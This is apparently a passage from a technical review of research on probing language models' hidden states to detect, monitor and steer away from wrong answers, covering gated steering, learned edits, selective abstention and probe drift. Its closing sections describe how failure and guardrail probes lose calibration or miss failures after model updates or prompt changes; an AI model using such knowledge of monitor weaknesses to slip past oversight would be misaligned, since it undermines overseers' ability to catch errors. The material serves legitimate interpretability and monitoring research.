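The experiments are limited as evidence about failure probes because the wrong numbers came from the researchers' templates. They show how a model checks a given solution, not how it responds to its own mistakes. They also tested only additions of two single-digit numbers. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence that the two functions are separate.

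### Conflict before commitment

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks at two kinds of failure in medical models that take both images and text. In the first, a misleading sentence overrides what the image shows. For example, a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, the text mentions that the patient has no cough, and the model answers that there is no pneumonia. In the second, the researchers mask the important part of the image, and the model gives a diagnosis instead of answering that it can't tell.

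Researchers trained two probes at each layer of Hulu-Med 4B: a conflict probe, which predicted whether the prompt contained conflicting evidence, and a failure probe, which predicted whether the model would fail. For misleading text, the conflict probe levelled off at an AUROC above 0.97 around layers 17 to 21, and the failure probe peaked three to five layers later. The researchers then suppressed a small set of attention heads selected for causing this failure. The conflict probe worked as well as before, but the failure probe became much less accurate.

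The intervention also changed the model's answers. When the misleading text came before the question, the model followed it in 44.6% of cases without the intervention. Suppressing the selected heads reduced this to 14.4%, while suppressing random heads reduced it only to 40.8%.

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting the conflict before it commits to the wrong answer. That fits the data, but detecting a conflict is different from detecting an error. The conflict is a property of the prompt, like the dates that Fadnavis and colleagues could decode even from an untrained network. A prompt with misleading text would also produce the conflict signal on runs where the model answered correctly despite the text.

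The drop in the failure probe is also limited evidence of a separate failure signal, because a successful repair can weaken the probe whether or not the model has one. In world B, the probe reads the task coordinate, so it stops predicting failure when the answer is corrected. The experiment does support the claim that information about the conflict can remain when the model resolves the conflict differently.

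The order was similar for the masked images. A probe could detect the missing evidence from the early layers onwards, and the failure probe peaked around layers 22 to 27. But suppressing the heads that the researchers had selected for this failure had a different effect, making the failure probe's accuracy rise and fall irregularly across layers instead of dropping. They suggest that the intervention rearranged a competition between answering and abstaining.

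### Right values in failed runs

A comparison needs both the model's answer and the right one, which may not be available when the model fails. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word to each of two names (KEY1 = apple, KEY2 = banana), with hundreds of filler tokens after each assignment, and then ask for the word assigned to the first name. They call a wrong answer a *procedural hallucination* when the prompt determines the right one.

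They separated the runs in which the model answered with none of the candidate words from those in which it chose the wrong one. On the wrong choices, a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word 74% of the time with 256 filler tokens and 39% of the time with 512. Picking at random from the about 50 candidates would be right 2% of the time. In a version where one name receives several words in turn and the question asks for the first, the probe recovered the right word 35% of the time with 256 filler tokens and 12% with 512.

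The 2% baseline is probably too low. If the model usually answers "banana" when it is wrong, a probe could do well just by finding the other assigned word in the state, without any information about which name it belongs to. A random choice among the listed words, as in the binding study, would be a stricter baseline.

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to get more direct evidence about where these errors arise. When they copied states from successful runs into failed ones, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late MLPs tended to corrupt it. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. So the model could answer when the information was close by, although the repetition also gave it many fresh copies of the answer.

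Hidden states from failed reasoning can also lead to the right answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one copied state produced the right answer, even though some of the written reasoning had ended in a wrong answer.

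That figure counts the best of many attempts. If each of 500 independent patches had a 1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. Patches from the same reasoning aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a single success may mean little. The share of patches that work is more informative. It was higher for a random correct chain of reasoning than for a random incorrect one 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.82). Because this compares chains from different questions, some of the difference may reflect how hard the questions are.

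*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* went on to use the successful patches. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had produced the right answer, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the last state of the direct prompt to point along the result. They kept the state's length the same. Over 25 tasks, this gave the following average accuracies:

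| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| Average of the unsuccessful states | 9% | 16% |

The gain in the third row depends on knowing the right answer, because the researchers used it to sort the states. The direction may carry the answer itself, much like the pushes towards a chosen word in the binding study. When the researchers trained a regression to predict the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt.

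The fourth row matters most for failure directions. A probe could tell the two kinds of state apart on new questions (average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80), and a probe trained on one task worked better than chance on almost all the others. So successful states have something in common, but steering along the average direction for a task didn't help, which suggests that the part that repairs an answer is specific to the question.

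None of these studies shows that the model compares the right value with the one it gives. Often both values can be decoded, like r and s in the sign example, but the researchers made the comparison, using the correct answers they already had.

### Confidence apart from the answer

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides an older and clearer example of separation, although it concerns confidence rather than error. The paper describes *entropy neurons* in the last layer, which change how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, mostly without changing which token is most likely.

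A model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to get one score per token. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the state's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on these scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Their output still makes the state longer, so when layer normalisation rescales the state, it shrinks everything else in it, including the part that determines the scores.

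Suppose only two tokens matter and their scores are 4 and 2. The first has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the state, normalisation halves the scores to 2 and 1. The first token's probability falls to 0.73, but it is still the more likely of the two. GPT-2 seems to use this side effect to control its confidence.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly worsens the model's predictions when the model is right, but limits the penalty when it is confidently wrong. The neuron can protect against errors in general this way without any information about whether a particular prediction is wrong. It becomes more active when text repeats, a situation in which the model tends to be very confident, and disabling attention heads that detect repetition lowers its activity. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron's activity from rising above its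 usual level on repeated text, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%.

A signal that appears after the answer is a better candidate for an error flag. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) draws on *second-order* models from neuroscience, in which confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation that can disagree with the choice already made. The paper examines the internal state of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the line break just after the answer. Earlier work had found a representation of confidence there that influences the model's stated confidence and can differ from the probability the model gave its answer.

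When they corrupted the information about the answer, the signal at the line break could restore the model's ability to detect its errors. They report that this signal also indicates whether the model knows enough to correct the answer. The results held on trivia questions and on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another.

In these models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a signal at the line break after an answer can't have helped to produce that answer. Changing the signal there can't damage the answer, even if the model used the same direction to produce it. The change can still affect later text, including an attempt to correct the answer. Erasing the direction only at the line break, and then at every token, would therefore help to distinguish whether the model needs the signal to evaluate its answer from whether it needs the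 same direction to find one.

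## Can an intervention fix failures without disturbing the task?

An intervention raises a model's accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it breaks, and a model that is already fairly accurate has many more answers to break. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an intervention repairs 20% of the 300 errors. That is 60 answers, so it must break fewer than 60 of the 700 right ones, or about 8.6%. In general, if the accuracy is a and the intervention repairs a share r of the errors, the share d of right answers that it breaks must satisfy

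d < r(1 − a)/a.

With the same repair rate, the limit is 20% for a model with 50% accuracy and 2.2% for one with 90%.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Intervening does more good than harm when the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d). An agent built on the model GLM failed 85.3% of the time, above its threshold of 74%, and the interventions either helped or made no difference. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the interventions rescued 7 runs and ruined 11.

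Adding a fixed vector is a poor way to fix failures without disturbing the task, because it moves every state by the same amount, including the states of runs that would have succeeded. In world B, adding the vector raises t from 1 to 2 in the failed runs and from 2 to 3 in the correct ones. This did no harm because later layers work correctly whenever t is above 1.5. If they worked only when t was between 1.5 and 2.5, the same vector would fix 20 answers and break 80. Different failures can also need different corrections, which no single vector can supply. Other interventions make the change depend on the state.

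### A small network

Liu trained a small neural network to edit Llama's states on the medical questions. It compresses the 4,096 numbers in a state to 64, expands them back to 4,096 and adds the result to the original state:

h′ = h + f(h).

Training rewarded the network for moving overthinking states towards the average correct state, and penalised it slightly for changing states from correct runs. At layer 16, it corrected 140 of the 1,273 test answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, a gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.025). The unedited model scored 66.8%, so the network corrected about 33% of the wrong answers and changed about 12% of the right answers to wrong ones. If it had corrected the same number, it could have made up to 16% of the right answers wrong without lowering overall accuracy.

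The evidence for this gain is moderate. The 95% interval, calculated from the repairs and breakages, runs from about 0.4 to 5.2 points. Liu treats the network as a separate question from the 29 fixed configurations and doesn't correct the p-value for them. If the network were counted as one of 30 tests, its result would need a p-value below about 0.002 under a Bonferroni correction. But the edited model's 69.7% is above the range of the unedited model's scores (64.0% to 67.4%). A second run and a control network trained on shuffled labels would help show whether the gain is real.

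Liu concludes that the entanglement is partial, because a nonlinear edit can avoid directions that the task needs. But the network differs from the fixed vectors in other ways too. It can treat each state differently, and its training discouraged changes to correct runs. Its average edit was 3.07 units long, about twice the usual 1.5, although Liu calls the two comparable. Training a linear map with the same objective and comparing the results could show whether nonlinearity matters.

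### Steering only when failure is likely

A *gate* applies an intervention only when a probe predicts failure. Suppose a push repairs 20% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. Over 1,000 answers from the model with 70% accuracy, it repairs 60 and breaks 70, a net loss of 10. If a gate applies the push to only 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, the push repairs 36 and breaks 14, a net gain of 22.

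*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula:

new error rate = e(1 − DR) + (1 − e)FB,

where e is the old error rate, D and F are the shares of wrong and right answers that the gate flags, and R and B are the shares of those flagged answers that the intervention repairs and breaks. The paper had models regenerate flagged claims instead of steering them. For claims about molecular formulas, e was 0.22, D was 0.82 and R was 0.97. With no breakages, the formula predicts a new error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

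Liu tried four versions of gated steering on 300 medical questions. At each token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the code steered the model if the estimate was low. Accuracy changed by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was significant. The best version repaired 45 answers and broke 37. Its gain is almost as large as the small network's, but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the two experiments don't show that the network works better than a gate.

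The gate also left most tokens steered. Liu trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, but partway through an answer it estimated the chance of success at below 0.5 for 93% of tokens. With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, the code still steered 61% of tokens. A better-calibrated gate might not have been enough, because Liu found no correlation between the probe's confidence in an answer and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

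A gate can reduce damage just by reducing the amount of steering. To control for this, *VERS* (2026) compared a probe gate with random skipping while steering reasoning models away from redundant doubt. The gate was meant to skip steering when a useful check might be starting. Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with a similar number of random skips, so the gate was no better than chance at choosing where to skip.

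Gating worked better on the agent failures in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which were labelled by when an overseer had to step in. Under criteria fixed in advance, gated steering removed most of these interventions in a Qwen model, while control directions behind the same gate had almost no effect. Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made interventions more frequent. In a Gemma model, however, a control direction for writing style removed 89% of interventions, compared with 63% for the direction fitted to the behaviour. The paper concludes that the selectivity comes from the gate. When the states were split into learned features, ten features detected the behaviour about as well as the full probe, but the entanglement remained.

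Gating has helped most clearly when steering targets something other than wrong answers. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered a model to refuse more unsafe requests. Steering on every prompt cut the model's MMLU score from 68.8% to 36.0%, while steering only on prompts that a classifier judged unsafe left it at 66.2%. The gated model still refused 85.9% of unsafe requests in one test set, up from 58.3% without steering.

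Gates have also helped when steering models to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), gated steering towards "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors by 25 points in Qwen, while ungated steering that did the same harm to correct answers raised it by 12. The advantage of gating was only 4 points in LLaMA and 2 in Gemma. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that ungated steering made a model abstain on many maths problems it could solve, and that a gate greatly reduced this. Steering a model to abstain is easier than steering it to the correct answer because abstaining is the same response for every question.

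### The smallest push that satisfies the probe

A gate can also set the size of the push. MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues, uses a probe that predicts error. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes it, MERA finds the shortest vector that brings the predicted error down to a chosen level α. For a linear probe sigmoid(w·h + b), that vector is

v = −[(w·h + b − ln(α/(1 − α)))/‖w‖²] w

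if the predicted error is above α, and zero otherwise.

In world B, where the probe is sigmoid(15 − 10t), setting α to 0.1 moves t from 1 to 1.72 in the failed runs and doesn't change the correct runs. This repairs all 20 failures, even if later layers need t to be below 2.5. In world A, the same method lowers the flag from 1 to 0.28. The predicted error also falls to 10%, but the model still misreads the number and gives the wrong answer.

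According to *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), MERA consistently outperforms several other steering methods and notably improves accuracy. This is the main evidence that a failure probe can guide a repair, and it conflicts with Liu's result. The tasks may explain the difference, because MERA was designed mainly for supervised tasks rather than open-ended text. If most errors on a task are in the same direction, as in the triage study, shifting the model towards one answer may be enough to improve accuracy.

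A failure probe can also trigger a second attempt instead of steering the model. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered vision-language models along a probe's direction for the number of objects in a picture. This improved counting at some steering strengths and worsened it at others. The researchers then used the error signal only to decide when a model should reconsider its answer.

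### Learned edits

*Representation fine-tuning* (ReFT) learns an edit to the hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) gives the formula for its low-rank version, LoReFT:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors. Rh contains the state's current values along those directions, and Wh + b contains new values calculated from the whole state. The edit replaces the old values with the new ones and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

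If W equals R, the edit is fixed steering, which adds the same vector to every state. If W and b are zero, it is plain erasure of the chosen directions. The edit can also set a direction to a fixed value. In the version of world B where t must stay between 1.5 and 2.5, let R be (1, 0), W be zero and b be 2. The edit then sets t to 2 in every run, which repairs the 20 failures and leaves the 80 correct runs as they were. In a real model, t would probably also carry information about the particular question, and W would have to preserve it.

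*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats LoReFT with four directions as a competitive baseline. This version of LoReFT trains about 33,000 numbers in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector and about 528,000 for Liu's network. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports strong results for ReFT on commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and following instructions.

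Those results show that a small edit can improve performance on a task, but ReFT doesn't use a failure signal. Liu lists ReFT among the methods still to try on the medical failures. Success there wouldn't show that the failure direction was useful, because training could choose quite different directions. A more informative test would fix R to the failure direction, train only W and b, and compare the result with the result for a random R. ReFT's formula also doesn't stop an edit from changing directions that matter for refusal, as *RefusalGuard* points out, or directions that matter for the task.

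### Nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure, including LEACE, can leave information that a nonlinear classifier could recover. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, remove this information with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a state x into an erased version z. The decoder receives z together with the concept's label c and tries to reconstruct x. Training minimises

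reconstruction error + λ × (statistical dependence between z and c).

The decoder already has the label, so z doesn't need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the label, no classifier can recover the concept from z, and z keeps as much information about x as any representation independent of the label could.

The proof assumes that the concept and the remaining content together determine the state, that no two combinations give the same state, and that the concept is statistically independent of the remaining content. Training isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect reconstruction or independence, but in a simulation, small departures from the independence assumption caused only small losses. On BERT's representations of biographies, the method reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, close to chance.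 A classifier for the person's profession still scored about 74%, compared with 56% and 61% with two versions of an earlier method.

Simai and colleagues tested the method on gender, race and toxicity, but not on failure. Failure is harder because it can be a relation between other values in the state. In the earlier example, the state holds the written sign s and the right sign r, each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the run is correct when the signs match. LEACE would change nothing here, because the average state is (0, 0) for both correct and failed runs. A perfect nonlinear eraser could keep s or r, but not both, because together they determine whether the run failed. Any eraser that fully removes the failure signal therefore also removes a value that the task may need, even though the example meets the conditions of the proof.

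The decoder can also steer if we give it a label other than the true one, such as "correct" for a failed run. If z contains r, the decoder changes the written sign to the right one, but if z contains s, it changes the stored right sign to match the mistake. The paper's guarantee for steering needs an extra assumption that excludes symmetric cases like this one.

### Predicting whether steering will work

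It would save effort to know in advance whether a direction can steer the model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses two scores for this. *Linear accuracy* is how often the logit lens gives the right next word at a layer. The other score is how often it does so after a small trained network has adjusted the state. Together they define three regimes:

| Regime | Accuracy with the network | Linear accuracy | Expected result of adding a contrast vector |
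|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not yet represented | Low | Low | Fails, as would any other method |
| 2. Present but not aligned with the output | High | Low | Fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| 3. Aligned with the output | High | High | Works |

Billa tested 24 pairs of answers, such as two continents, on five models. The highest linear accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. This correlation comes partly from concepts that score about zero on both measures. Without concepts whose linear accuracy was below 0.1, it was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Probe accuracy predicted the effect of steering much less well. In one test, a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

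The regimes don't cover every kind of steering, because Nadaf's function vectors worked best at early layers, where the logit lens could rarely decode the answer.

It is also unclear how to apply the scores to failure, because a model that makes a mistake isn't about to write the word "wrong". Liu adapted them by projecting each state onto the overthinking direction and choosing the best cut-off, which gave an accuracy of 58.6%. This is not Billa's linear accuracy, because it doesn't use the model's output step. Liu compared the 58.6% with a probe accuracy of 81.5% and concluded that the signal is present but not aligned with the output.

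But the 58.6% is for telling overthinking from other runs, while the 81.5% is for telling it from correct runs. It is probably fairer to compare the 58.6% with the 62.3% balanced accuracy of the probe for overthinking against other failures. If the 58.6% comes from the same runs, it must also be balanced accuracy, because always guessing "not overthinking" would beat it in plain accuracy. The gap would then be about 4 points instead of 23.

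Liu also applied the output step to the overthinking direction itself and got unrelated words and fragments, such as "Knight" and "iagnostics". This is closer to Billa's method and suggests that the direction has no simple effect on the next word, but it can't show whether the direction influences the reasoning in some other way.

Other predictors use the states from which researchers compute the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector.

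Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

squared distance between the two averages / (total variance of one group + total variance of the other).

The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. In artificial data where the true direction was known, the ratio tended to be higher when the estimated vector was closer to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). A noisy contrast vector may therefore fail because it points in the wrong direction.

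The medical failures would have a low ratio, because the spread within each class was two to four times the distance between the averages. If that spread is the square root of a class's total variance, the ratio is between 0.03 and 0.13. But a high ratio wouldn't guarantee a repair, since the flag in world A would have a very high one. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how far steering shifted a model's preference between two given options, which is different from making it find the right answer. They also tested only contrast vectors on multiple-choice data, and they note that their results are correlations.

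Liu's proposed threshold for the specificity ratio is even weaker evidence. It is based on only two directions, refusal and overthinking, so any other difference between them would fit the results equally well.

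## How well can an entangled signal monitor for failure?

Monitoring requires less of a failure signal than correction does. A monitor computes a score, w·h + b, from the hidden state h without changing h, so it can't harm the task computation, however much the signal overlaps with that computation. The monitor only needs the relation between score and failure in past runs to hold in new ones. Correction works only if changing the score also changes the outcome.

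A monitor also doesn't need one particular direction, since Liu's probe weights and contrast vectors predicted failures about equally well. But entanglement may still matter indirectly, because a signal made up of task content could change whenever that content changes.

### Declining to answer

In *selective abstention*, a system gives an answer only if a monitor rates it as likely enough to be right. The share of questions it answers is its *coverage*. Liu trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer, and compared it with five measures of uncertainty that also need only a single answer. The AUROCs were:

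| Signal | Held-out training runs | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, layer 21 | 0.716 | 0.610 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.505 | 0.569 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.505 | 0.567 |
| Gap between the two highest-scoring tokens | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Length of the hidden state, layer 31 | 0.510 | 0.506 |
| Length of the hidden state, layer 21 | 0.530 | 0.427 |

The probe's lead of 0.041 on the test questions has a p-value of 0.009, just below the 0.010 threshold after correcting for five comparisons. But the baselines are weak. Liu computed them from the same last-token states as the probe, and at that point entropy measures how sure the model is about what follows its answer, which may have little to do with the answer itself. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, higher than the probe's, but it also lowered accuracy from 68.9% to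 63.2%, whereas the probe doesn't change the model's answers.

When the system answered only the 60% of test questions that the probe rated highest, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. By these figures, it withheld about 211 wrong answers and 298 right ones, or half of all its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones. That is worthwhile only if giving a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as bad as withholding a right one. At 70% coverage, accuracy was slightly higher, at 72.5%. The answers added between 60% and 70% coverage were therefore right about 74% of the time, so the probe's ranking did little to separate right answers from wrong ones in that range.

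### Choosing among several answers

If a model can answer each question several times, the agreement between its answers is a stronger signal. Liu reports an AUROC of 0.804 for agreement across ten answers per question. This figure appears to come from the training questions, so it should be compared with the probe's 0.716 rather than its 0.610.

The probe can also pick one of several answers. On the test questions, at a temperature of 0.8, a single answer was right about 65% of the time. Picking the answer with the highest probe score and taking a majority vote both improved on this:

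| Answers per question | Highest probe score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 72.7% |

The probe's lead with three answers could easily be chance (p = 0.17), and the vote's lead with ten is borderline (p = 0.053). The vote improves with more answers but the probe doesn't, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer with an unusually high score, which the probe then picks.

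This experiment is better evidence than the AUROC that the probe detects something about individual runs, because question difficulty can't help choose between answers to the same question. Choosing among ten answers with the probe gained 5.3 points (p < 0.0001), although the probe could have been using length or wording.

At least one of the ten answers was right on 94.2% of the questions. Much of the apparent room for a better selector may be due to luck, though, because ten random guesses on a five-option question would include the right answer 89% of the time.

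### A change of temperature

Liu attributes most of the fall from 0.716 to 0.610 to the change in temperature, from 0.8 in the training runs to 0.1 in the test runs. The contrast vectors at those two temperatures had a cosine similarity of only 0.41.

A rough calculation, which is not in Liu's paper, gives a fall of about the right size. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and let d be the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

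AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the standard normal probability of a value below x. An AUROC of 0.716 corresponds to d = 0.81. If the states vary equally in every direction, rotating the true direction until its cosine with the probe is 0.41 reduces the gap to 0.41 × 0.81 = 0.33, and the AUROC to 0.59. Since the states vary far more along some axes than others, the close match with 0.610 may be a coincidence.

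New questions are an unlikely cause, because cross-validation that kept all runs of a question in the same fold gave an AUROC of 0.727. But the types of failure also changed. In a sample of training questions, knowledge errors made up 69% of the failures at the lower temperature, compared with a third in the original data. When Liu reweighted the original failures to match this mix, the contrast vector barely rotated (cosine above 0.98), but knowledge errors could still be harder to detect. Scoring the same probe on test questions answered at a temperature of 0.8 would help separate the effect of temperature from that of the new questions.

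### Which failures does a monitor miss?

A single AUROC for all failures can hide large differences between types of failure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by whether the model could still have recovered. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard maths problems from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every wrong attempt, they had the model try again 8 or 16 times from the start and from each of about 60% of the steps.

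The share of continuations that end in a right answer estimates the chance of recovery from that point. The *best reachable value* at a step is the highest share at that step or any later one, and the attempt counts as unrecoverable once this value is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the shares are 0.5 at the start and then 0.25, 0.375, 0 and 0 after four steps. The best reachable values are 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the model lost its chance at step 3. Subhnil and colleagues define three types of failure:

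- A *capability gap* is unrecoverable from the start.
- A *near miss* is still recoverable at the last point tested.
- A failure with a *point of no return* (a "PIT" in the paper) starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through.

Their main probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states from two layers at every step and predicts whether the final answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is reliably above zero but below the 0.05 margin that the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe contributed some information that those features lacked.

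The researchers counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right:

| Type of failure | Share of failures, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Point of no return | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. Only 17% of the 8B model's attempts were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of failure above 50%. A lower cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong attempts were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.81 could catch about 66% of the wrong attempts while flagging 20% of the right ones. About 41% of the flagged attempts would then be wrong.

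A stricter cutoff wouldn't necessarily remove the difference between the types. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, the miss rate for the 8B model was still 12.5 points higher for failures with a point of no return than for near misses. For the 4B model, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set for an effect to count.

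It may be that a model past the point of no return has settled on its wrong answer, much as in the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, while in a near miss the model is still undecided at the end. Subhnil and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't measure which types of failure the text classifier misses, so the same pattern might be visible in the text.

Another probe on the same hidden states ranked the two recoverable types of failure in the opposite order. For wrong attempts, this probe learned to predict the chance of recovery at each step instead of the final outcome. When a random point-of-no-return failure from the 8B model was paired with a random near miss, the main probe rated the point-of-no-return failure as more likely to be right in 76% of pairs, and the new probe did so in 40%. For the 4B model, the figures were 67% and 36%.

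The training labels probably explain much of the reversal, because near misses by definition still have a fair chance of recovery at the end. However, the two probes also differed in attention pattern, step weighting and training schedule. A monitor's designer therefore has to choose between estimating the chance that an answer is wrong, which is useful for abstaining, and the chance of recovery, which is more useful for deciding whether to continue an attempt or start again.

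The main probe missed capability gaps and points of no return about equally often, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell the two apart. It used features from *transcoders*, which approximate a model's MLP layers with a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. For the 8B model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline that didn't use the model's internals. The same method applied to the hidden states reached 0.646. The classifier works only on a finished attempt already known to be wrong, so it could guide a second attempt but not detect the failure.

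### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor would be more useful if it could also locate the point of no return, because the model could then go back to the step before it. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a *length rule*, which ignores the content of the attempt. If an attempt has L steps, the rule predicts that the point of no return is step f(L − 1), rounded to a whole number, where f is the same for all attempts. This works fairly well because the point of no return usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

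On 2,289 failures from the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. It didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the chance of recovery at each step, and it scored 43% against the rule's 50%.

The probes for the 4B model didn't simply learn the length rule. In about a third of cases, only the probe or only the rule was right, and these cases were split about evenly between the two. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one weighting of the training data, but with another the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

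Problems with the data could be hiding a better signal. For about half of the attempts, the state the researchers recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of recovery is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail 17% of the time, which makes the position look hopeless. Two rounds of labelling the same 815 attempts gave different failure types for 84 of them.

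The main probe's estimate for the 8B model was only 0.5 points lower at the failing step than at other steps in a similar position. A separate error flag that switched on at the failing step should have made that step easy to find, so this result gives no evidence of such a flag at the two layers the probe reads, although it doesn't rule one out elsewhere.

### New tasks, prompts and weights

Entanglement is a reason to expect a monitor to drift. Suppose an update to the model in world B doubles the scale of the task coordinate, so that correct runs have t = 4, failed runs have t = 2, and later layers now need t above 3. The old probe, sigmoid(15 − 10t), gives the failed runs a failure probability of 0.007, so it misses every failure. Its AUROC is still 1 because it still ranks the failed runs above the correct ones. An update could also move the separate flag in world A, but we would not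 expect a change of task alone to move it.

Failure probes lose accuracy on new tasks. Liu's medical probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on science and engineering questions, while a probe trained on those questions reached 70.0%. Even a new prompt may disrupt a probe. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), researchers adapted a model by prompt tuning or prefix tuning, which add learned vectors to its input. Probes for a task's labels scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under the prompt they were trained on, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after the adaptation. Padding of the same length also lowered the probes' scores, so the drop need not come from anything the model learned.

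Most of the evidence on changes to a model's weights comes from probes that detect harmful requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If the scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce that rise. Shifting every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged.

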